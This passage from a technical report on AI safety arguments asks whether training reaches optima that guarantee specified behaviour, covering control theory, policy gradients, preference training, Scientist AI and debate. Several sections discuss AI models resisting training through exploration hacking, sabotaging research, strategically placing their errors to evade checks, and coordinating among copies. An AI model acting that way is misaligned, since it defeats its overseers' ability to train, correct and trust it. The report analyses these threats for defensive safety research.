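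*Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (Wang and Tang, 2026) gives a gradient-free method for the case where the controller observes the full state. With high probability, the method gets within ε of the optimal worst-case cost after a number of cost evaluations of order d/ε³, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of entries in K. Halving the error takes about eight times as many evaluations. Also with high probability, every controller the method tries is stable, which matters if trying one means running a real machine.

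The specification can also be a constraint. In *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) consider only controllers whose worst case stays below a fixed limit, and among these they minimize an upper bound on the average cost. Every stationary point is again a global minimum, but there may not be one. In one example, the cost keeps falling as the controller approaches the limit, and the best value lies on the boundary, which the constraint excludes. Loosening the limit enough restores a minimum inside the allowed set.

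### How close this comes to the full argument

Robust control is the closest existing example of a landscape theorem combined with a behavioral guarantee. H∞ optima are generally not unique, but they all share the same worst-case bound, which is what the specification concerns. Claim 4, that all minima behave alike where it matters, therefore follows from the choice of objective.

However, the guarantee does not depend on the landscape. For a known linear system, engineers can compute J for any stable controller, and the resulting bound holds even if the controller is not optimal. The landscape theorem implies that direct search can also find the strongest available bound. Classical methods already find that bound by solving equations or convex programs when the model is known, so the theorem is most useful where people search without writing the model down.

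All of this also requires the system to be linear, and the computed bound requires the model to be right. In the example, if the state decays on its own at half the assumed rate, the controller k = −0.1 has a worst case of 0.55 instead of 0.30. If the state instead grows on its own at a rate above 0.1, the system is unstable and there is no bound. Robust control can allow for model errors if someone can bound their size in advance. Fazel and colleagues list robustness without a model as an open question.

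### Controllers that see too little

Restricting the controller can make the landscape non-benign even when the system is linear. In static output feedback, the controller has no memory and reacts only to its current measurement y, through u = −Ky. Fatkhullin and Polyak (2020), in *Optimizing Static Linear Feedback*, give an example with three state variables, one measurement and one adjustable gain k. The system is stable only for k between −0.2 and 0 or for k above 1. Each range has its own minimum, and the cost is infinite at the edges of the ranges, so descent that starts in one range cannot reach the other. With more damping, the two ranges merge into one, but the cost still has two local minima.

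The convex lifting fails for static output feedback because most points in the lifted set correspond to controllers that would need information the measurement does not contain. Fatkhullin and Polyak state that this problem has no convex reparametrization.

Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi (2019), in *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains*, prove that for a system with one input, one measurement and n state variables, the stabilizing gains form at most n/2 separate ranges, rounded up. Decentralized control, where each part of the controller sees only part of the state, can produce far more regions. *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) tests its methods on a family of systems whose number of separate stable regions grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, exceeding 10,000 for 20 state variables. Theorems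 for such problems give much weaker guarantees. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) proves only that training reaches a point with a small gradient.

If the controller has a memory, the result of Zheng and colleagues applies again. A larger class of models can have a better landscape than a smaller one, as with extra columns in matrix recovery.

### Reinforcement learning in small problems

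Reinforcement learning usually does not assume a linear model. A policy gives each action a probability in each state, and training tries to maximize total reward, with later rewards discounted. In the simplest setting, called tabular, the policy has a separate softmax parameter for every state and action. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent on this objective converges to an optimal policy, though for the softmax the proof does not bound how long this takes.

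A single state with two actions shows why it can take very long. If the actions pay 1 and 0, and the better one has probability p, the objective is simply p. It has no spurious maximum or saddle at any finite setting. But the derivative with respect to an action's parameter is that action's probability times its advantage over the average reward. Here this equals p(1 − p), so an action that the policy rarely tries yields almost no gradient, however good it is. The table gives the time for p to reach one half, measured as the number of steps times the step size, for small steps:

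| Starting probability of the better action | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 13.8 |

The natural gradient rescales each update, which cancels the small probability. It underlies popular methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). But the table assumes exact gradients. If an action's reward can be learned only by trying it, an action with a probability of one in a million will usually go untried for hundreds of thousands of attempts.

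Training can also make the best action less likely. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 5, 90 and 5 percent. The probability of the best action falls at first, because the gradient mostly raises the probability of the second-best action, which is already common. In 2020, Jincheng Mei and coauthors proved that ordinary gradient ascent gets within ε of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. But their bound also contains the factor 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has in any state during training, so a c of 0.001 multiplies the bound by a million.

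*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can take an astronomically large number of steps even when all actions start out equally likely. Its example has at most three actions per state, and training uses exact gradients. The states form a chain with delayed rewards, so slow learning in one state slows learning in states further along. If one state takes T steps to learn, the state two places further along takes at least about T^1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 steps, the state twenty places further along takes at least about 10¹⁷³. In general, the number of steps grows doubly exponentially with how far into the future rewards count.

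The same weakness could let a model resist training. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes "exploration hacking", in which an agent deliberately avoids its best answers so that training does not change its behavior. This could cause harm even if every policy that maximizes the reward is safe.

### The optimum of preference training

Developers often fine-tune a language model to give answers that people prefer. A reward r(y) scores each answer y to a prompt, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. For one prompt, training maximizes

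Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the model's probability for the answer and π₀(y) is the reference model's. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference.

The optimum has an exact formula. Let

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only at π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

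Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2. At β = 1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the second answer gets a probability of 0.45. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and its probability is 0.86. Any answer that the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. If every forbidden answer scores at least D below every other answer, training to the optimum divides the odds of a forbidden answer by at least exp(D/β), which is a guarantee about behavior if the reward is right.

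The formula also makes it possible to check how close a trained model is to the optimum, π*. The model's shortfall from the best objective value equals β times its KL divergence from π*. If the shortfall is 0.002 at β = 1, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability the model assigns to any set of answers is within about 3 percentage points of the probability under π*.

But measuring the shortfall requires Z, and rare answers can dominate Z. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, while all others have a reward of 0. At β = 1, the optimum gives that answer a probability of 99.8 percent. Someone who sampled 10,000 answers from the reference model would almost certainly miss it, estimate Z as 1 and wrongly conclude that the reference model was already optimal. Training from samples would probably miss it too.

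### Why uniqueness does not carry over to the weights

The proof assumes that each answer's probability can be set freely. If each answer has its own softmax parameter, every critical point still computes π*. In a neural network, answers and prompts share weights, many weight settings can give the same distribution, and some distributions may be unreachable, so bad optima can return. Suppose that, in the two-answer example, the network adds v·ReLU(w) to the reference model's log-odds for the second answer. Wherever w is negative, the objective is flat, as in the earlier ReLU examples, and training leaves the second answer's probability at 0.1, although the unique best distribution gives it 0.45 at β = 1.

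Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for π* to give the reward. The difference in reward between two answers is then β times the difference in log(π*/π₀), because Z cancels. DPO assumes that the probability of people preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of this difference, and fits the model directly to their choices. If the data cover enough pairs and people's choices follow the logistic function, the optimum is again π*. For example, if people prefer the first of two answers 80 percent of the time, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first against the second under π₀ by 4^(1/β), or about a million at β = 0.1.

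A finite dataset may not determine the optimum. If it contains a single comparison, the DPO loss has no minimum for any β, because it keeps falling as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's goes to infinity. The loss also depends only on this ratio. A model that gives the preferred answer 90 percent, the rejected one 9 percent and a third answer, which was not in the comparison, 1 percent has the same loss as a model that gives them 1, 0.1 and 98.9 percent, even though the second model almost always gives an answer that nobody has judged.

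## Objectives designed to make honesty optimal

Preference training rewards the answers people prefer, which may be false. Two alignment proposals, Scientist AI and debate, instead use objectives whose optimum is meant to be an honest system. Claim 5 of the safety argument, that the optimal behavior meets the specification, would then hold by design. Scientist AI's optimum is a set of correct probabilities, and debate's is the best strategy in a game between two models. Both proposals still need training to get close to the optimum.

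### A loss that is zero only at the right probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part generates theories about the world, and another answers questions by averaging over them. Each theory should appear in proportion to its Bayesian posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior times its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. The prior halves with each additional bit needed to write the theory down.

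Turning these products into probabilities means dividing by their sum over all theories, which are far too many to list. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to sample in the right proportions without computing that sum directly. It builds an object x, such as a theory, in steps from an empty start s₀ to sₙ = x. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train it with the following loss on each sequence of steps, or trajectory:

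(log [Z · F(s₁|s₀) ⋯ F(sₙ|sₙ₋₁)] − log [R(x) · B(s₀|s₁) ⋯ B(sₙ₋₁|sₙ)])².

R(x) is the target score, which here is the prior times the likelihood. F gives the probability of each next step, B gives the probability of each possible previous step, and Z is a single trainable number.

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then for any trajectory that ends at x, Z times its forward probability equals R(x) times its backward probability. Over all trajectories that end at x, the forward probabilities add up to P(x), the chance that the network produces x, and the backward probabilities add up to 1, so Z · P(x) = R(x). Adding this up over every x shows that Z is the total score, so the network samples exactly in proportion to R. For two theories that score 3 and 1, Z is 4 and the network samples them with probabilities of 75 and 25 percent.

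If the network writes each theory as text from left to right, only one trajectory leads to each theory, and the loss becomes (log Z·P(x) − log R(x))². In the simplest case, every choice of next symbol has its own softmax parameter, so training can adjust log Z·P(x) separately for each theory. If training draws trajectories from a fixed distribution that covers a finite set of theories, the average loss is a weighted sum of squared errors in these logarithms. Any parameter setting with an error then has a nonzero gradient, so the landscape is benign and has no saddles. But this argument fails, as it did for preference training, when theories share weights in a neural network.

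### Whether more computation brings the model closer

Bengio and colleagues claim that more computation brings a Scientist AI closer to the right answer, because the objective has a single solution and the network can generate its own training examples. Data would still limit how much can be learned about the world from the posterior, but not how well the network approximates the posterior. They say current AI systems, by contrast, tend to become more deceptive with more computation.

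Because the optimum is known to be zero, a clearly nonzero loss on any trajectory proves that the model has not reached it. But even when the loss is near zero on the sampled trajectories, the model can have a large error on others, as it can on rare answers in preference training. If the example above included a third theory with a score of 996, that theory's true posterior probability would be 99.6 percent. If the network gave it a probability of one in a billion and Z stayed at 4, the average loss over the network's own samples would still be below one millionth.

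Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They compare training to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and write that "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, but this protects only against missing theories somebody has already proposed.

More computation would eventually find the missing theory, but the search can take a very long time. Unknown parities, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently, are hard here too. Every wrong subset of the bits fits about half of the examples, so the scores of the theories already tried give almost no information about which one is right. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that even basic Bayesian inference on graphs of moderate size takes exponential time in general. It suggests the weaker goal of producing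 outputs that are computationally indistinguishable from the true posterior.

No theorem shows that training brings a real network's loss to zero. A finite network may also be unable to represent the posterior, in which case its lowest possible loss is above zero and unknown. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

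Even at zero loss, the objective determines a unique answer only when a question's premises are consistent. The probability of an event given an impossible premise is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could shape these answers in ways that influence people, and they want to exclude such questions.

### LawZero's 2026 result

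In July 2026, the nonprofit LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper by a team led by Bengio. The paper's Predictor approximates a posterior. The safety argument bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause more than a set amount of harm even when deployed with a guardrail. The argument therefore does not rest only on training reaching the optimum.

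A Predictor would be dangerous in this sense only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks and that training does not directly reward them. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the training as "consequence-invariant", meaning that the Predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training score.

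The training data also separate facts from claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts, and everything else as a record of who said what, when and where. The Predictor must then estimate whether a statement is true, instead of learning to repeat human errors and lies.

The result depends on assumptions about the training dynamics and on the claim that dangerous Predictors are sparse, which the paper argues for and then takes as a premise of the proof. Errors in a network can have a common cause, which would make dangerous Predictors less rare than if errors were independent. For example, one wrong estimate of a chemical's toxicity could make many dangerous plans look safe at once. If a Predictor instead underestimated harm independently on each question with probability 10 percent, it would do so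 on all 20 of a given set of questions with probability 10⁻²⁰. The guarantee also covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor, not those that arise if people build an agent around it.

### Debate and its safety case

In AI debate, one model answers a question and another tries to show that the answer is wrong. They narrow the dispute until a human can judge what remains. If the answer is a large piece of software, they might end up disagreeing only about which version of a library it uses. The judge's decision determines both models' rewards, in the hope of making honesty the best strategy.

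Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the game, where neither debater can gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
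3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

The first claim is that training achieves good enough play. The second, the asymptotic guarantee, is that such play implies approximate honesty. As evidence for the first, Buhl and colleagues would check that further training brings diminishing returns. They also point out that a polynomial-time method finds equilibria in tabular leader–follower games, although debate between neural networks is not tabular. They have no good evidence that gradient descent avoids getting stuck in a local minimum. They guess that exploration hacking is the bigger danger, and they know of no robust way to rule it out.

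### Prover–estimator debate

Earlier debate protocols could reward dishonesty through obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can locate. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a fast test that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false, but neither can find out which without factoring the number.

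*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the second debater doesn't need to find the flaw. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one probability to challenge and must say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, and if it obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. The reward is proportional to the error, so the prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

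The theorem requires arguments that are not too sensitive to errors in any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρp. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies do is 4-stable. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct is only 10-stable. If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

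In the corrected theorem, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every sufficiently exact equilibrium. With ρ = 4, three levels of subclaims and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees more than 95 percent correct answers if the equilibrium is exact to within 0.01/4⁴, or about 0.00004, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. The prover must also have, for about 99.996 percent of questions, a stable argument that it can fully answer.

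Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose an endpoint check based on the prover's average payoff. In this example, an honest prover can earn at least 1/256 on questions that meet the conditions, while a strong enough estimator can limit a prover that is right 95 percent of the time to about 0.95/256. The difference is about 0.0002, so if payoffs typically vary by 0.1 from one debate to the next, measuring the average that precisely takes about 250,000 debates. The check also requires a strong estimator, because a dishonest prover can earn a high payoff against a weak one.

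The theorem shows that a strong enough estimator exists but doesn't show that training finds it. The proof constructs the estimator by online gradient descent on a convex problem, but each step uses the correct answers, which nobody has. UK AISI describes the construction as an exponential-time algorithm and thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable. The finished estimator takes much less compute to run, but its size still includes a factor of 8^q for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

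### Why an equilibrium is harder to reach than a minimum

Gradient training can fail to converge in a game even if each player's own problem is easy. Suppose one player chooses x to make xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. Each player's objective is linear in that player's variable, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, they circle the equilibrium forever. With a step size of 0.1, they spiral outward, and their distance from it grows by about 64 percent every 100 steps.

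Training the players at different speeds can help. If y must stay between −1 and 1 and always takes its best value for the current x, the first player's loss becomes |x|, which descent can bring close to zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this leader–follower structure, with the prover as leader, and recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover. The estimator must then come close to its best response every time, so a benign landscape for its loss would help.

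Even finding an approximate local solution can be hard. In 2020, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved that this task is PPAD-complete for smooth min-max problems when constraints link the two players' choices. It is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. In minimization, by contrast, gradient methods find an approximate critical point in polynomial time.

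### Games with hidden convexity

Some games become simple in terms of what the players' parameters produce. Suppose the players train a and b, but the objective depends only on x = tanh a and y = tanh b:

½x² + xy − ½y².

The first player minimizes this and the second maximizes it. It is convex in x and concave in y, but not convex in a. If both players follow their gradients in infinitely small steps, the quantity

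x²/(1 − x²) + y²/(1 − y²)

falls at a rate of 2(x² + y²). It therefore keeps falling until the players approach the equilibrium at (0, 0). Without the two squared terms in the objective, the quantity stays constant and the players cycle.

In 2021, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras proved convergence from suitable starting points for a wider class of games with this kind of hidden structure. But their proof requires separate parameters for each hidden variable, while a language model uses the same weights for every argument it makes. Nobody has shown that debate between language models has such a structure.

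UK AISI looks to singular learning theory for evidence of convergence without convexity. Buhl and colleagues suggest using it to find training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward, which could be a sign of exploration hacking. So far this is a research direction, not a convergence theorem. UK AISI also asks whether some critical learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an honest equilibrium.

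### Where the remaining errors fall

A guarantee that a system is honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases limits how often it fails, but not which cases it fails on. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, but UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could strategically control where they occur.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 percent, and sabotage requires five particular actions to be wrong. If errors are independent, the probability that all five are wrong is 10⁻¹⁰. But if the agent can choose where to fail, it can make all five errors and still stay within the ten expected at that rate. Repeated checks also rely on errors being independent. Buhl and colleagues would accept a research paper only if it passes several debates. If each debate independently misses a serious flaw 1 percent of the time, three debates all miss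 it once in a million cases. But if an argument that fools the judge in one debate also fools the judge in the others, all three still miss the flaw 1 percent of the time.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error. They also assume that sabotage takes more bad actions than the error rate allows, and they reset the agent's data center between tasks so errors cannot build up. They note that copies of the same model might still coordinate. The approach is limited to settings where a few errors do little damage, because continued training can correct a mistake only after the system has made it.

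## Whether knowing the minima tells us how a model behaves

If claims 1 to 3 of the safety argument hold, training on real data reliably reaches a global minimum. But models at different global minima may still behave differently, which would make claim 4 false, or they may all behave badly, which would make claim 5 false. Either can happen even when the loss is convex.

Suppose a linear model returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single data point with input (1, 0) and output 1. Its loss, half the squared error, is ½(w₁ − 1)². Every weight vector (1, c) is a global minimum, but at the input (0, 1) the model returns c, which can be any number. The loss doesn't depend on w₂, so gradient descent leaves c at its starting value. The trained model passes every endpoint check because its loss is exactly zero.

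By contrast, the minima of the running example ½(xy − 1)² all compute the same function.

### Equal scores, different behavior

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 1.2, D = 1 both give a rate of 0.2 per day. But with the first pair, 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak, and with the second only 1.5 percent. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended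 on the value of D at which training started.

Neural networks that fit the same training data perfectly can perform very differently on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) used plain SGD to train image classifiers on correct labels, starting either from random weights or from weights already trained to fit random labels on the same images. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, both versions classified every training image correctly, but the first got 84.8 percent of new images right and the second only 56.0 percent. The second stayed closer to its starting weights, changing them by about 21 percent of their final size, compared with 95 percent for the first.

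This took deliberate sabotage, and Liu and colleagues note that networks trained from independent random starts tend to do equally well on new images. That holds for new images of the same kind but can fail when the inputs change.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On a test set like the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. The worst models apparently used the shortcut of accepting any second sentence made of the same words as the first.

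This difference did show in the shape of the loss landscape, though not in the value of the loss. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that used word order and the runs that ignored it lie in separate basins.

D'Amour and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on about 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

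| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would cope best with the corrupted ones.

Some differences between runs come only from which test examples were chosen. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 on unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from the choice of test examples. An effect this small cannot explain a range from 0 to 66 percent.

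### Newer language models

Some evidence suggests that training runs of larger models are more alike. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much language models' next-token probabilities differ between seeds. During training, the models became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never reconverged. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, so high average agreement can hide disagreement on unusual text.

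Fine-tuning can still give different results for different seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each of its models five times with the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters scored either 0.73 or 0.82 on a benchmark of harmful answers, depending on the seed. All the runs made the model more harmful, so the direction of the change was predictable but its size was not.

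Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better minimum by varying the schedule of step sizes while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. No run was clearly better behaved in general at a similar or lower training loss. The runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima with the same problem. The paper also cites Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than one that misbehaves only in the narrow domain. If so, training favors broadly misaligned minima more consistently than the variety of minima would suggest.

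Small details of the data can also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length produced much of the effect when a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behavior. A proof about behavior at the minimum would have to account for such details, because they are part of the loss.

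### Making the minimum unique

Regularization is the simplest remedy. In the linear example, adding a weight penalty ½μ(w₁² + w₂²) leaves one global minimum,

w₁ = 1/(1 + μ), w₂ = 0.

The model now always returns 0 at the input (0, 1). Claim 4 holds, but the data contain no evidence that 0 is correct. The 0 comes from the penalty, so claim 5 depends on whether small weights suit the task.

In practice, regularization often brings networks trained from different starting points to similar test accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added weight decay and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, ResNet18 reached 94.7 percent test accuracy from a random start and 94.2 percent from a sabotaged one. With weight decay alone, it reached 87.4 and 83.2 percent. These results cover only ordinary test images and do not show that the regularized networks agree on other kinds of input.

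A result by D'Amour and colleagues shows that a model's behavior can depend on chance even when its training objective has a unique minimum. They analyze a wide network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training only the second layer is a convex problem, and choosing the smallest weights that fit the data makes the solution unique for a given first layer. Two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same error on ordinary inputs, but a small shift of the inputs, chosen to harm one of them, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged.

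### Bounding the spread

A guarantee must also cover models that are only near a minimum. For a quadratic loss, we can calculate how much their outputs can differ from the outputs at the minimum. Suppose the model returns w·x, the loss is lowest at w*, and its Hessian H has only positive eigenvalues. At w* + d, the loss exceeds the minimum by ½dᵀHd, so if this excess is at most ε, then dᵀHd is at most 2ε.

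The output at x differs from the optimal output by xᵀd, which equals (H^(−1/2)x)ᵀ(H^(1/2)d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is no larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|xᵀd| ≤ √(xᵀH⁻¹x) · √(dᵀHd) ≤ √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

No smaller bound is possible, because a step d in the direction H⁻¹x reaches it.

In the linear example with μ = 0.01, the eigenvalues of H are 1.01 and 0.01. If the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, the output can be off by at most 0.014 at the training input (1, 0), but by up to 0.14 at (0, 1). To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 at (0, 1), training must bring the loss within 0.0000005 of its minimum. Without the penalty, the second eigenvalue is zero and the error at (0, 1) has no bound.

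For a neural network, the formula holds approximately near a minimum if x is replaced by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Flat directions can be left out if the output does not change along them. At the minimum (1, 1) of ½(xy − 1)², the loss and the output are both constant along the curve xy = 1. Leaving out the direction of this curve gives a bound of √(2ε) times the size of the input. For ε = 0.00005 this is 1 percent, which matches the direct calculation at the start of the report.

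Two problems limit the formula in large models. Language models typically stop training at points where the loss still curves downward in some directions, so H has negative eigenvalues and the derivation fails. The bound also covers only one basin, and the two groups of BERT models were in different basins.

### Listing every near-optimal model

Some model classes are small enough that people can list every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. These models form what is known as a Rashomon set. If every model in the set meets the specification, it doesn't matter which one training finds. If only some do, people can pick one of those.

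Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, are a good example. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 12,960 trees that apply two tests to every input and about 850 million that apply three. In 2022, Xin, Zhong and colleagues published an algorithm that finds all the near-optimal sparse trees, meaning trees with few leaves. It avoids trying every tree by dropping a partial tree as soon as a lower bound on its loss exceeds the cutoff for near-optimal trees. Ten such features allow only 1,024 inputs, so a computer can then check each tree it found on all of them.

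This establishes claims 4 and 5 together and needs no landscape theorem. But the number of trees grows very quickly with depth, reaching about 10¹⁸ at four questions, and nothing similar is feasible for a large network.

### Which minima training favors

If there are too many minima to list, we can ask which ones training is likely to reach. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives an answer for Bayesian learning. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient λ of a minimum. The volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε goes to 0, apart from logarithmic factors. If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2. At a minimum on the curve xy = 1, the loss curves upward in only one of two directions, so λ is ½ instead of 1. A low coefficient means that many nearby settings are almost as good.

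Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use Watanabe's theorem to compare two minima u and v after n samples. If ℓ is the average loss on the samples, the logarithm of the odds of u against v is approximately

n(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) log n.

The first term favors accuracy and grows faster with the number of samples, but the second can outweigh it until there are many samples. Suppose minimum u has a loss 0.01 higher than minimum v, with coefficients of 10 for u and 100 for v. Ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian learning then prefers the less accurate u until there are about 100,000 samples. If u and v fit the samples equally well, it prefers u however much data there is.

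Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple but misaligned solution could beat a complex, aligned one in this way. The theorem does not show that this happens in practice, because SGD does not necessarily find the settings that Bayesian learning favors. Their paper cites experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how small language models develop internal structure. Even a complete theory of this kind would not settle claim 4 by itself, because the coefficient is a single number, and two minima with the same coefficient can behave differently on a new input.

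### When the objective is wrong

If repeated training runs all share the same defect, the likely cause is the objective or the data rather than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because even the best model for the training distribution is wrong for the intended use. A benign landscape makes such failures more consistent, because every run reaches the flawed optimum.

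In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. One model predicts a car's exact position on a wide road slightly better than another, but has a 50 percent chance of hitting a rare hazard. Because hazards are rare, the first model can have the lower loss. They stress that such failures can persist even with unlimited data and perfect optimization.

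Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how small the flaw can be. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches, and each switch can send a train straight or make it turn:

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Value to people | Value in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
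| Turns | Turns (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The objective is right about three of the four states, but its optimum is the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, one wrong value can make the worst state optimal. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so an objective could be right about all but one of them and still have a catastrophic optimum. For continuous worlds, they construct a catastrophic objective within any tolerance by adding a thin spike at the worst state.

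These theorems show that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. The authors call the spike unnatural, and ordinary search would probably miss it. But Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on a softmax policy with separate parameters eventually finds the optimum for every reward, including one with a spike.

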